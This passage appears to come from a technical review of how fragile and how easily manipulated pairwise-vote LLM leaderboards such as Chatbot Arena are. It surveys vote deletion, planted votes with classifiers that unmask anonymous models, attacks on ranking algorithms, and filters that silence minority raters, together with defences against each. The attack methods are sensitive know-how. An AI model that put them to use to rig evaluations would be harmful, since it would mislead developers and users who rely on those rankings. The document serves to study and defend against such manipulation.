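| Chatbot Arena, AI judge | 9 | 9 | 6 | 21 |
| NBA basketball | 17 | 24 | 15 | 55 |
| Vision Arena | 28 | 50 | 25 | none found |
| WebDev Arena | 18 | 179 | 12 | none found |
| ATP tennis | 6 | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| MT-bench, human votes | 92 | 92 | 46 | none found |

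These added votes could have any result. In a milder version, the model with the higher score always won the added vote, so only the pairing of models could be chosen. Adding nine votes was still enough to change the leader on Chatbot Arena.

"None found" looks like a limit of the search rather than a sign of robustness. Two extra wins for the runner-up over the leader have about the same effect as reversing one result between them, so about 24 additions should be enough to swap them on WebDev Arena. But the search seems to add each possible result only once, so it can't repeat the most effective one. MT-bench has six models, so only 30 different results are possible, and most of those hardly affect the top two.

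### Why the deletion counts disagree

The two teams' deletion counts agree on three datasets and differ on four. Oyarhoseini and colleagues don't explain the differences. The most likely cause is the search, because each paper reports the smallest set that its own program found. Ties aren't the cause, since both papers count them the same way and the counts also differ for basketball, which has no ties. The data may also differ slightly, as the second paper lists four more votes for Vision Arena. Huang and colleagues confirmed each of their sets by refitting, so where the data match, the lower number is closer to the true minimum.

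The search for deletions clearly went wrong on WebDev Arena. When two models are closely matched, as in a 505-to-495 vote, reversing one vote should have about the same effect as deleting two. By the second paper's figures, one reversal is equivalent to between 1.5 and 2 deletions on the other six datasets, but to 15 on WebDev Arena.

The figure of three reversals for Chatbot Arena is also too high for the data that Huang and colleagues fitted. Reversing a loss helps the loser more than deleting it does, so if deleting two losses was enough to change the leader, reversing the same two must be enough. Either the search missed this pair, or the two teams' fits differ in a way that neither paper describes.

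### Allowing for uncertainty

The published leaderboard uses confidence intervals to decide which models share a rank, a more cautious method than ranking by score alone. Huang and colleagues found that such ranks can also be fragile. On WebDev Arena, for example, one model was alone in first place, and deleting a small share of the votes ended its sole lead.

Oyarhoseini and colleagues set a stricter test, in which the lower-ranked model must overtake the higher one by enough that their confidence intervals don't overlap. On average, this took about 13 times as many changes as just swapping the two. Similarly, if A leads B by 505 votes to 495, reversing six votes puts B ahead, but B needs 37 reversals for a statistically significant lead.

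The 13-fold figure doesn't apply to first place. For each dataset, Oyarhoseini and colleagues chose the two neighbouring models that looked easiest to separate in this way. On Chatbot Arena, these models ranked 22nd and 23rd. For this pair, the number of deletions rose from 2 to 19 and the number of reversals from 1 to 12.

### Two versions of the same model

GPT-4-1106-preview and GPT-4-0125-preview are versions of one model, released less than three months apart, so it is hardly surprising that two votes could swap their ranks. A user who picked the wrong one would lose very little.

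In 100 trials, Huang and colleagues also deleted a random 1% of the votes and refitted the scores. The leader kept its place in 77 of them. A random deletion of this size typically moves the gap between the top two scores by about a tenth of its standard error, so a leader that loses its place in 23% of trials must have been only about 0.07 standard errors ahead. If the site had collected all its votes again, the same model would have come first only slightly more than half the time.

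In the other eight rankings, the leader stayed first in all 100 trials, but this test is easy to pass. Even a lead of 0.3 standard errors, which is far from significant, would survive a random 1% deletion more than 99% of the time.

Huang and colleagues also tested the ranking without such a close rival. After they removed every vote involving the second-placed model, changing the leader took 38 deletions. With the models in second to fifth place removed, it took 63. They call the ranking "still remarkably sensitive" because 63 is only about 0.1% of the original votes. But most of those votes didn't involve the leader or its nearest remaining rival. The average model had about 1,800 votes, and 63 is 3.5% of that, a larger margin. The near tie therefore explains most of why deleting two votes was enough to change the leader.

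The overall order is also fairly stable. Oyarhoseini and colleagues looked for the reversals that would change the entire ranking the most. On Chatbot Arena, 30 such reversals lowered Kendall's τ, a measure of agreement between two rankings, from 1 to about 0.985. With 64 models, that means about 15 of the 2,016 pairs changed order.

Removing the most influential model, along with its 6.2% of the votes, had a larger effect. Twenty-eight other models changed places, and at least one moved by ten. If the Bradley–Terry model were exactly right, the true gaps between the remaining models wouldn't change, so this reordering must come from sampling noise or a poor fit. Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, warn that Bradley–Terry rankings can be biased when preferences form cycles. Deleting a few votes and refitting the same model can't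 reveal this bias.

### Fragile does not mean rigged

When first place depends on two votes, a leaderboard's operators have good reason to report a tie. Oyarhoseini and colleagues suggest that operators respond to fragile results by delaying updates or collecting more votes on the models concerned. Huang and colleagues recommend using prompts that better separate strong models and asking voters how confident they are.

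The count is much weaker evidence about manipulation. It doesn't show that anyone has cheated, and it applies to an adversary who can see every vote and delete whichever ones would change the ranking most. An outsider trying to change a leaderboard normally has to cast new votes, without being told which models wrote the answers.

Cheating can make a ranking look more robust. Suppose somebody adds 100 false wins for A to the record of 505 to 495. Putting B ahead now takes 111 deletions instead of 11. That is 10% of the votes, so A's inflated lead easily passes the 1% test.

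## Votes cast to move a leaderboard, and the defences

Chatbot Arena reveals the names of the two models only after a user has voted. This anonymity is the first obstacle for anyone who wants to plant votes, but it is easy to overcome. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, trained simple text classifiers on the responses of 22 models and recognised most of them with over 95% accuracy. (The lead author is not the Huang of the vote-deletion study.) The team warned the site's developers in August 2024, worked with them on defences, and tested its attack only offline, on a copy of 1.67 million real votes.

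### What a place costs in votes

The simulated attacker opens a match and checks whether either answer comes from the target model. If one does, the attacker votes for it, and otherwise leaves without voting. Huang, Nasr and colleagues counted both the votes and the interactions, meaning all the matches the attacker had to open.

| Target | Move | Votes | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (experimental) | 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
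| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| Llama-13B | 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |
| Llama-13B | 129th to 79th | 1,304 | 85,000 |

Taking first place required far more votes here than the two deletions Huang and colleagues found. This dataset is 29 times as large, and its top two models were not nearly tied.

The attacker's main burden is the number of interactions. When each match draws two of 129 models at random, the target takes part in only about one match in 65, and a site can track the other 64 even if the attacker never votes in them.

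The published vote counts are probably too low. The classifiers scored 95% in tests where half of the responses came from the target, but on the site nearly all responses come from other models. If the classifier raises a false alarm on 5% of those, the attacker will make six or seven false identifications for every correct one. The published counts nearly equal the number of matches in which the target would have appeared, so they seem to leave out votes cast by mistake. Including them would raise the 696 votes in the first row to about 5,000. The mistaken votes are spread across many models and hardly affect the ranking, but they count towards the attacker's vote limit.

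### Votes between two other models

An attacker can promote a target without waiting for it to appear in a match. Suppose the target A has beaten C 60–40, its rival B has beaten C 62–38, and A and B have never met. The fitted scores put B 0.490 above C and A 0.405 above C, so B ranks first. Four extra votes for C over B change B's record to 62–42 and cut its lead over C to 0.389, which puts A first. Promoting A directly would take six extra wins over C. Voting against B takes fewer votes because every loss by B is an upset, and upsets change the scores more than expected results do.

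Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, argue that with enough data, a vote between any two models can shift a third model's score, because each model's score depends on the scores of its opponents. Their informal proof doesn't establish how far the third model's score moves or in which direction, so the evidence that the effect matters comes from simulations.

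They used about 1.7 million historical votes to compare two attackers. One votes only for the target, and the other votes in every match, choosing the result that helps the target most. The table shows the six target models' average rank, which was 92 at the start. It counts every match the attacker enters, so its figures correspond to the interactions above.

| Matches entered | Votes only for the target | Votes in every match |
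|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 91 | 87 |
| 20,000 | 87 | 82 |
| 50,000 | 79 | 70 |

In another test with 20,000 matches, the site never showed the target. The first attacker gained nothing, but the second still moved the target up five or six places.

Min and colleagues say in their abstract that hundreds of votes can improve a ranking, but the smallest attack in their main tables uses 5,000 votes. The gains are also much smaller near the top. Twenty-two other models, many of them highly ranked, rose about two places on average with 20,000 matches, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose one.

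These simulations assume the attacker always knows which models it is comparing. A more realistic test used 25 models, about 23,000 votes and a classifier that sometimes misidentified the models. An attacker with the full voting history gained about five places on average, and one with only the public scores gained just under three. Voting only for the target gained fewer than two, even when every model was identified correctly. Keeping the vote records private would have roughly halved the gain from the stronger attack in this test.

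### Voters who don't care

Bad votes don't have to come from an attacker. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, took an early Arena dataset of about 55,000 votes and replaced 10% of the labels with random ones, as if those votes came from people who clicked without reading. Of the three models they followed, one rose from 39th to 34th, one fell from 36th to 41st, and one stayed at 21st.

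Replacing 10% of the labels with coin tosses is equivalent to flipping 5% of them at random. Such flips pull all the scores closer together and favour no model, so two five-place moves in opposite directions look like chance among models with similar scores. By contrast, when Zhao and colleagues simulated 10% of votes being cast deliberately for the target, each of the three models rose by at least four places.

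Careless voters are hard to identify by their disagreement with others, because careful people also disagree. Zhao and colleagues gave four computer science students clear guidelines and unlimited time to rate answers to open-ended questions on five qualities, such as reasoning and organisation. Their agreement ranged from −0.12 to 0.27, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. An attacker could hide among careful voters by asking questions that have no clear best answer.

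### What each defence adds to the bill

Huang, Nasr and colleagues write the cost of an attack with N interactions as

⌈N/m⌉ × (price of an account) + N × (price of an interaction) + (price of the classifier),

where m is the number of interactions the site allows per account and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With no defences, one free account is enough and interactions cost almost nothing. The classifier is then the only real expense, and they put it at no more than $440. Arena already had some defences at the time, including bot detection, so this was never the actual price of an attack on the site.

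The formula shows how each defence would affect the 45,000 interactions needed to take first place. The limit of 100 and the price of one cent are examples, since the paper doesn't estimate either.

| Defence | Effect on the attack |
|---|---|
| Login alone | One account to buy |
| Login, with 100 interactions per account | 450 accounts to buy |
| A bot check costing one cent to pass | $450 more |
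| A new prompt for every interaction | $99,000 more |

Requiring voters to log in needs to be combined with a rate limit, because otherwise an attacker can cast every vote from one account. The rate limit is useless, however, if new accounts are free. Linking each account to a phone number or social media profile raises an attacker's costs, since the attacker needs hundreds of these and an honest user usually has one already. Some honest users may still stay away or behave differently once they have to identify themselves.

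*Exploiting Leaderboards* takes a middle course.

*Exploiting Leaderboards for Large-Scale Distribution of Malicious Models* (2025) proposes that official rankings count only votes from verified, logged-in users. A separate open ranking could include everyone's votes, and a widening gap between the two would be a warning sign.

The $99,000 is the cost if the attacker has to train a new classifier for each new prompt, at about $2.20 each. But Min and colleagues' classifier picked the right model out of 25 about 79% of the time on prompts it had never seen, so an attacker can use one classifier for many prompts. Requiring new prompts may therefore add much less to the cost than the table suggests.

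### Testing a voter's record

A site can also look for people whose votes don't resemble anyone else's. Huang, Nasr and colleagues propose a likelihood test. The fitted scores give the probability that an honest user would cast each vote, and the test adds these up as

T = −2 Σ log P(vote),

so T is large for a user with many surprising votes. The site then simulates many honest users and flags the real one if fewer than 1% of the simulated users have a T at least as large.

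Suppose a user has voted in 20 matches, each with an 80% favourite. An honest user picks the underdog four times on average, and just under 1% of honest users pick it nine times or more, so the test flags any user who reaches nine. An attacker who votes at random whenever the target is absent picks the underdog about ten times. The test catches roughly three-quarters of such attackers after 20 votes.

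The test fails against an attacker who uses the public ranking to vote like everyone else in matches without the target. Only matches with the target can then reveal the attacker, and the target usually doesn't appear in 20 random matches. The test also misses favouritism in even matches, where both results have a probability of one half, so T is the same whether a user picks the target every time or half the time. Counting how often each user votes for each model would catch this, given enough matches.

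Huang, Nasr and colleagues suggest adding a little random noise to the published scores to catch attackers who copy the ranking. Someone who votes according to these scores will repeat the errors introduced by the noise, so the site can compare how well the true and published scores explain that person's votes. More noise makes these attackers easier to catch but the public ranking less accurate.

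At a 1% false alarm rate, the test could wrongly flag almost 4,800 of the dataset's 477,322 users. Users cast only 3.5 votes each on average, and an attacker with many accounts can keep each account's record equally short.

Min and colleagues tried three defences against their own attacks. Suspending users who gave the same answer many times in a row removed 80% of the gain from the crudest attack, in which the attacker abstains whenever the target is absent. The likelihood test caught some of the other strategies, but an attacker who mixed in some ordinary votes cut the detection rate to 20% and kept more than 85% of the gain. The third defence discards any new vote against a model whose predicted chance of winning is above a threshold. With the threshold at 70%, the strongest attack still gained six places, down from ten. This filter also discards every honest vote for an upset above the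 threshold, so it exaggerates score gaps, as trimmed likelihood does.

### On the live site

All the gains so far come from simulations. In October 2024, Zhao and colleagues ran a small trial on the real site, using a program that submitted 100 prompts and voted for a tie each time to avoid distorting the ranking. The program got past the bot checks of the time, but the trial didn't show that it could have kept going for 45,000 matches.

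The Arena team said in a note in Huang, Nasr and colleagues' January 2025 paper that it was not aware of any attempt to manipulate the leaderboard. This is weak reassurance, because a careful attacker can easily pass the likelihood test. According to the paper, the team was adding login and Google's reCAPTCHA bot check to its existing defences.

Companies can also game a leaderboard without casting false votes. Singh and colleagues described in 2025 how some developers had tested several private versions of a model on Arena and published only the best result. If ten versions are equally good, the highest of their scores will be about 1.5 standard errors too high on average. Voter checks can't prevent this, because every vote is honest.

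### Attacks on the ranking algorithm

An attacker with access to the stored votes can aim for an exact result. In *A Tale of HodgeRank and Spectral Method*, Ma, Xu and colleagues (2022) let the attacker add, delete or reverse any number of comparisons to put a chosen item first.

Their attack on HodgeRank runs the method backwards. For ±1 votes, the least-squares scores satisfy

Σ_j n_ij (θ_i − θ_j) = wins of i − losses of i

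for every item i, where n_ij is the number of votes between i and j. An analyst knows the vote counts and solves for the scores. The attacker instead fixes the scores it wants and solves for vote counts that would produce them. Ten items have 90 counts, one for each possible winner and loser, but only nine independent equations. There are usually many solutions, and the attack picks the one closest to the real counts. Ma and colleagues prove that, if a solution exists and the attacker knows all the data, HodgeRank returns the desired scores.

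For Rank Centrality, the attacker builds a random walk that spends the desired share of its time at each item, then converts the walk's probabilities back into votes.

The attack's success is unsurprising because the number of edits is unlimited, but the edits can be worryingly small. In one simulation with ten items, the attack moved the second item into first place, even though the altered vote counts had a correlation of 0.999 with the originals.

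Ma and colleagues also used ballots from a 2002 Irish election with 14 candidates, converted into 652,817 comparisons. The HodgeRank attack produced exactly the desired order in all 12 trials, even when the attacker could see only part of the data or only the final ranking. One version of the Rank Centrality attack did equally well, and another failed every time. (The real election didn't use either algorithm.)

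The attack was much less precise on 8,017 judgements of which of two photographed people was older. Against HodgeRank, it put the chosen photograph first in 14 of 15 trials but scrambled the rest of the order, so an operator who had kept an earlier ranking would notice. Kendall's τ between the desired ranking and the actual one never exceeded 0.34.

Few attackers can rewrite stored votes, and nobody can change the result of a finished match. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Manipulation against Rank Aggregation*, therefore study an attacker who can only insert false comparisons as the data arrive, without knowing what will come next. They model this as a game between the attacker and the ranker and prove that an equilibrium exists, though it may favour either side.

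They also prove that random sampling offers no protection, because a large enough random sample of the incoming comparisons will contain about the same share of false ones as the full stream. By their bound, about 54,000 comparisons are enough for 129 models to keep the two shares within five percentage points of each other with at least 95% probability. But the attacker still has to outweigh the honest data, because it succeeds only if the mixture of honest and false comparisons supports its preferred ranking.

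### Rules that are harder to rig

The number of changes an attacker needs also depends on how a leaderboard combines its results. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) uses the theory of elections to study this for benchmarks with many tests. The models are the candidates, and each test is a voter who ranks them by their results. A developer who trains a model on a test's questions is, in effect, bribing that voter to rank the model first.

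They calculated how many tests a developer would have to corrupt to put each model first under each of four rules. The table gives the median over all models for two benchmarks, MMLU (57 subjects, 22 models) and BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks, 4,507 models).

| Rule | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average score | 28% | 54% |
| Highest median score | 40% | 50% |
| Beats or ties every rival on at least half of the tests | 51% | 50% |
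| Highest average win rate against the other models | 78% | 92% |

The average score is vulnerable because a large gain on one test can make up for small deficits on many. Suppose a model trails the leader by an average of five points over 57 subjects, or 285 points in total. If it scores 40% on five subjects, raising those scores to 100% gains 300 points and puts it first. Under the win-rate rule, the gain from any one test is limited by the number of rivals the model overtakes on that test.

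These calculations assume the best case for someone who cheats, in which training on a test gives a perfect score and does not harm performance on other tasks. Real contamination may raise scores less and can make a model worse at those tasks.

Gordienko and colleagues did not test Bradley–Terry scores, but the win-rate rule is closely related. If every pair of models had met equally often, Bradley–Terry would rank them by total wins, in the same order as the win-rate rule. The percentages don't apply to Arena, though, because corrupting one test lifts a model above all its rivals on that test, while a false vote changes a single result.

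A drawback of the win-rate rule is that a model's win rate depends on which other models are in the table. Adding a few weak models that one contender beats more reliably than another can change which model ranks first. HELM, a widely used collection of benchmarks, originally ranked models by average win rate. Partly because of this drawback, its developers chose the average score for a new version in 2025.

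## Discarding outliers or silencing minorities

A leaderboard that flags voters with many surprising votes will flag honest people with unusual tastes as well as cheats. Most robust methods share this problem because they treat disagreement as evidence of error. A vote for a program that doesn't run over one that does is a mistake, but people can disagree about whether a blunt answer is better than a gentle one without anyone being wrong.

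### Eighty-five to fifteen

Suppose 85% of raters prefer A to B and vote for A 90% of the time. The other 15% prefer B and vote for B 90% of the time. A's share of all votes is 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.1 = 0.78, so the pooled score gap is log(78/22), or about 1.27. If the analyst removes the raters who prefer B, A wins 90% of the remaining votes and the gap rises to log 9, or about 2.20.

Now suppose that the honest raters all prefer A and the 15% are malicious and answer backwards, as in the adversarial mixture model. The malicious raters also vote for B 90% of the time, so the votes are the same, but now 2.20 is the right answer and 1.27 is the corrupted one. A crowd in which everyone picks A 78% of the time would also produce these votes. No number of anonymous votes on this one pair can distinguish the three cases.

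Even if the minority is honest, 1.27 is not the only reasonable estimate of the score gap. It gives the correct probability for a randomly chosen person's vote, but the average of the individual score gaps is 0.85 × 2.20 − 0.15 × 2.20, or about 1.54. A designer can't learn from either number that 15% of users prefer the other answer.

Removing votes instead of raters makes things worse. Of every 22 votes for B, 8.5 come from people who prefer A, and trimmed likelihood can't distinguish these chance upsets from the 13.5 votes from the minority who prefer B. Dropping 15 of the 22 leaves 78 votes for A and 7 for B, which gives a gap of 2.41 and overstates even the majority's preference.

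### What else the analyst can collect

Repeated answers from identified raters can rule out the third case. If each rater judges the pair twice, independently, the two answers match 82% of the time in a divided crowd and 66% of the time in a uniform one. But the malicious raters are just as consistent as an honest minority, so repeated answers don't distinguish the first two cases.

Raters' answers about other pairs are more useful for distinguishing minority preferences from corruption. People who like blunt answers presumably agree with everyone else about which of two programs runs, while raters who reverse every comparison do not. But a patient adversary will answer honestly except on the pairs it cares about. Other kinds of evidence have similar weaknesses.

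| Evidence | What it can reveal | How a patient adversary can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Rater identities | Which votes came from the same person | Use many accounts and vote rarely from each |
| Repeated answers | Whether a rater has a stable preference | Give the same false answer every time |
| Stated reasons | Whether a rater read both answers, and what the rater values | Have a language model write plausible reasons |
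| Consistency within a group | Whether dissenters share a taste | Coordinate, which makes false votes more consistent than honest ones |
| Known demographics | Whether opinions differ by age, region or culture | Lie about them, or pay real members of the group |

Each check makes an attack harder. But an adversary who passes all of them has supplied the same data as an honest minority would, so no statistical method can tell the two apart.

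### Filtering by agreement

Developers of reward models often filter anyway, and their benchmark scores improve. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, collected 40 million preference pairs and kept 26 million. People checked a small set of labels, and language models labelled more pairs using those judgements as a guide. Reward models trained on the results then screened the remaining data for consistency with their predictions. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the selected pairs averaged 79.3 on seven benchmarks, against 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which was almost nine times as large. Liu and colleagues attribute the improvement to both the amount of data and the selection.

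A simpler filter drops every pair where a separately trained reward model's ranking contradicts the label. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) reports that this improved DPO training on almost all benchmarks, for both Llama and Qwen models. Removing some of these labels doesn't necessarily silence anyone, because many came from an AI system, and people agreed with the AI's labels in UltraFeedback only 59% to 68% of the time.

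*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents SelectiveRM, a method that matches labelled examples to the model's predictions. It penalizes a match if the texts differ in meaning or if the label differs from the predicted one. It can leave a chosen fraction of the examples unmatched, so it drops those with the largest penalties and trains on the rest.

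To test SelectiveRM, Pan and colleagues flipped some of the training labels in three datasets. On HelpSteer, ordinary training gave a mean squared error of 0.083 and SelectiveRM gave 0.063. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the errors were 0.089 and 0.057. The best of 15 other noise-handling methods reached 0.066 on the first dataset and 0.062 on the second. Because the researchers planted the errors, the test shows that the filter works when disagreement is error. They acknowledge that it may fail if bad labels follow systematic patterns like those of good ones. A minority's honest labels pose the opposite problem, because they contradict the consensus on similar texts.

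In the same paper, a standard tool for finding label errors flagged 3.6% of HelpSteer, 39% of HH-RLHF and 48% of SHP, so a filter based on it could remove nearly half of a dataset. If 48% of SHP's two-way labels were wrong, the labels would be barely more accurate than coin tosses. Many of the flags may instead reflect differences in taste between the Reddit communities that supplied the data. If the tool judged each response separately, it may also have flagged poor replies labeled "preferred" only because the alternative was worse.

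### Whose labels a filter removes

Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested three filters on two datasets in which earlier quality checks had identified the spammers. In one, 123 people rated the harmfulness of 350 items, and 19 of them were spammers. In the other, 207 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk answered 16 survey questions about their work, and 40 were spammers. The first filter scored people by their average agreement with others. The second, CrowdTruth, also scored agreement but allowed for ambiguous questions. The third, MACE, estimated how often each person gave the true answer instead of spamming.

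On the survey, no filter classified people more accurately than a rule that removed nobody. Removing a spammer raises this accuracy, and removing a genuine rater lowers it by the same amount. So at least half of the people a filter removed were genuine, however many it removed. On the harmfulness data, MACE and the simple agreement filter beat the remove-nobody rule only when they removed fewer than 10% of raters, and they did best at 2% to 4%. Fleisig and colleagues recommend removing less than 5%, because removing more moved the average ratings away from those of the genuine raters.

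The filters did badly because they rely on spammers being erratic. Most of the real spammers had answer patterns like everyone else's, and the recognisable ones gave nearly the same answer every time. Someone who always picks the most common answer can agree with the crowd more often than a thoughtful dissenter. In simulations, all three filters caught spammers who answered at random, but the two based on agreement missed those who always gave the most common answer.

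These data are ratings, but a similar problem arises with comparisons. In the 85–15 example, someone from the majority agrees with a randomly chosen vote 72% of the time, a coin-tosser 50%, and someone from the minority 28%. A filter based on agreement about this pair would therefore remove the whole minority before any coin-tossers.

Fleisig and colleagues did not break down the removed raters by demographic group. Some evidence of unequal removal comes from other kinds of data. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of data annotation, cites findings that an automated filter excluded LGBTQ+ people and older women at higher rates than their share of the raw data. In interviews for *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (2024), one curator described quality filters that removed African-American and Hispanic-American vernacular. Neither finding concerns preference labels, but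 a reward model trained on filtered text could have the same bias when judging them.

### Separate scores for separate groups

*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) reverses the usual filter. To train a reward model for a cultural minority, it keeps only the minority's pairs on which a general reward model disagrees with the label. This reduces the amount of training data but raises the share of mislabeled pairs. If the minority's true preferences differ from the general model's predictions on 20% of pairs, and 10% of the minority's labels are errors, the filter keeps 18% of all pairs because of real differences and 8% because of errors. The error rate therefore rises from 10% among all pairs to 31% among those kept.

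That method requires knowing who belongs to the minority. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons*, instead infer the groups from the votes. They assume that there are r types of rater, each with its own Bradley–Terry scores, and proceed in three steps:

1. For each rater, count every item's wins minus its losses in that rater's votes.
2. Group the raters whose counts are similar.
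3. Fit a separate set of scores to each group.

The counts are much less noisy than the full records. With 20 items, a full record has 190 entries, most of them usually empty, while the list of counts has only 20. Wu and colleagues also prove that a few misplaced raters do only limited harm to a group's scores, which helps if an adversary infiltrates the group. However, the theorem that limits how many raters are misplaced assumes groups of equal size, and its constants are large. With 1,000 items and 1,000 raters of two types, it requires about 340,000 comparisons from each rater to guarantee that at most 14% of each group is misplaced.

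An AI developer with several groups but only one chatbot must still choose how to treat them. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, propose protecting the worst-off group. They alternate between assigning each rater to the reward model that best explains that rater's votes and refitting each model to its raters. They then look for the policy that maximises

min over groups u of (expected reward for group u) − β × (divergence from the original model),

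where β sets how strongly to penalise changes to the original model. Each training step improves the policy for whichever group currently has the lowest reward.

In their experiments, GPT-4 simulated two groups of raters with different preferences. When the groups were the same size, a single reward model predicted one group's choices correctly 67% of the time and the other's 70%. When the first group was ten times as large as the second, the figures were 72% and 42%, so the model did worse than random guessing for the smaller group.

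They then trained chatbots and used GPT-4 to judge them against the original model on 50 prompts. The table shows win rates averaged over three pairs of groups. In the 10:1 row, the second group is smaller.

| Training | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model, equal groups | 55.2% | 52.9% |
| One reward model, 10:1 | 55.0% | 45.4% |
| MaxMin | 56.6% | 57.2% |

Chakraborty and colleagues seem to have trained MaxMin on equal groups, so the fair comparison is with the first row. With so few prompts, each average has a standard error of about four points, so the advantage could be due to chance.

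The MaxMin objective has two awkward features. First, adding a constant to one group's rewards changes no predicted vote but can change which group counts as worst off, so the analyst has to choose a common zero. Second, group size doesn't matter. In the 85–15 example, suppose each group's less preferred answer has a reward of zero. A chatbot that gives answer A with probability q then has an expected reward of 2.20q for the majority and 2.20(1 − q) for the minority. Ignoring the penalty, the smaller of these is largest at q = ½, so MaxMin gives each answer half the time, and would do so even if the minority were 1% of users.

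### Leaderboards that represent factions

*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule in which the size of a group does matter. Suppose 60% of users rank six models in the order a, b, c, d, e, f, and 40% rank them in exactly the reverse order. Bradley–Terry puts a, b and c in the top three, the three models that 40% of users like least. A second population has the same pairwise win rates, but each user's favourite is a, b or c, and f is always the fourth choice. Bradley–Terry gives both populations the same ranking, although f belongs in the top three only for the first population.

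Their criterion, local stability, requires that no more than 1/k of users prefer the same model outside the top k to every model in the top k. The ranking of the first population fails because 40% of users prefer f to all of the top three, which is above the limit of 33%. The criterion entitles a 15% minority to a place in the top seven, where the limit is about 14%, but not in the top six, where it is about 17%.

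Their algorithm builds a top k in rounds. In each round it adds a small set of models that suits many of the users who are still poorly represented, then sets those users aside and continues with the rest. They prove that the share of users who prefer some excluded model to the whole top k is at most about 16/k. For a complete ranking, the best version of the proof gives a bound of 64/k, which is uninformative for k up to 64 because a share can't exceed 1.

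In simulations, the method did far better than that. Haghtalab and colleagues took the top 20 models on Arena and simulated users, each with a ranking scattered around the Bradley–Terry ranking for one of 20 prompt categories. When the scatter was small, the method's rankings satisfied local stability at every k, while the overall Bradley–Terry ranking violated it at k = 4 and k = 5.

Arena would have to collect its votes differently to use this algorithm, which chooses each user's comparisons based on earlier answers and assumes that a user always ranks the same two models the same way. To find the top five models with a 5% error tolerance and a 5% chance of failure, each user would have to make about 18,000 comparisons, ignoring constant factors in the formula. Arena users in the vote-rigging data averaged 3.5 comparisons each.

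### Raters who exaggerate

An honest minority may also be tempted to exaggerate its preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a rater gains by doing this under MaxMin. Answer a has ½ unit of each of two features, and answer b has ¾ of a unit of the first and none of the second. Rater 1 values only the first feature, at 1 per unit, and rater 2 values each feature at ½ per unit. Answer a is worth ½ to each rater, while b is worth ¾ to rater 1 and ⅜ to rater 2, so MaxMin picks a. If rater 1 pretends to dislike the second feature, at −1 per unit, a appears to be worth nothing to rater 1. MaxMin then picks b, and rater 1's true reward rises from ½ to ¾.

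A method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with k raters, every strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average reward in the worst case. The proof relies on a classic result that, with three or more options, a strategyproof voting rule must either follow one fixed voter, choose between two fixed options, or pick at random among such rules. Suppose each of 100 raters has a different favourite answer worth 1, and all share a second choice worth almost 1. Following one rater gives a total reward of about 1, while the shared second choice gives almost 100. If there are only two answers, as in the 85–15 example, a majority vote is strategyproof and this loss doesn't arise.

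They avoid the worst case by assuming that a policy can adjust each feature of its behaviour independently. Their method fits reward weights to each rater's comparisons separately, takes the median weight for each feature, and chooses the policy that does best in the worst case allowed by the uncertainty. If a rater wants more of a feature whose median weight is negative, their own weight is already above the median, so exaggerating doesn't move it. With d features and n comparisons per rater, the most a rater can gain by lying is of order √(d/n), multiplied by a factor for how well the data cover the possible policies.

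The price is accuracy. The loss in average reward is at most of order

√(d/k) + k√(d/n),

with another coverage factor on the second term. With 100 raters and ten features, the first term is 0.32, and the second falls to 0.1 only when each rater makes ten million comparisons, ignoring constants and coverage.

The first term should vanish as raters are added, but only if the median weight approaches the average, as it does when opinions are spread symmetrically. In the 85–15 example, the median score gap stays at 2.20, the same as if the analyst had deleted the minority, while the average gap is 1.54. Both favour A. If the 85% instead preferred A by only 0.2 and the 15% preferred B by 2.2, the average would favour B by 0.16, but the median would still favour A. The median resists exaggeration by ignoring how strongly people feel, so it also discounts strong preferences that a small group holds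 honestly.

### An opening for attackers

The main objection to protecting small groups is that an attacker can pretend to be one. Under MaxMin, a few coordinated accounts can claim half of the chatbot's answers if the clustering step treats them as a group, which is more likely because they vote consistently. Local stability limits the damage by tying a faction's claim to its share of users. An attacker who controls 15% of the accounts can force a model into the top seven, but one who controls 1% can't force it even into the top 100. This protection works only if the leaderboard counts people rather than accounts, so it needs the same login checks and rate limits as any other leaderboard.

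Attackers can also exploit filters. Suppose that 55 of 100 raters always choose A and 45 always choose B, and that a site discards everyone who disagrees with the majority. An attacker who adds 11 raters for B gives B a 56–55 majority. Without the filter, this would only lower A's share from 55% to just under 50%, but with the filter, the site discards all 55 honest supporters of A and A's share falls to zero.

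An analyst who can't tell which kind of group is present can publish the scores with the disputed raters (1.27 in the 85–15 example) and without them (2.20), and keep the removed votes so that others can check the decision. Few analysts do this. Of the 22 datasets Fleisig and colleagues considered, only two were still available with several answers per question and the known spammers' responses.
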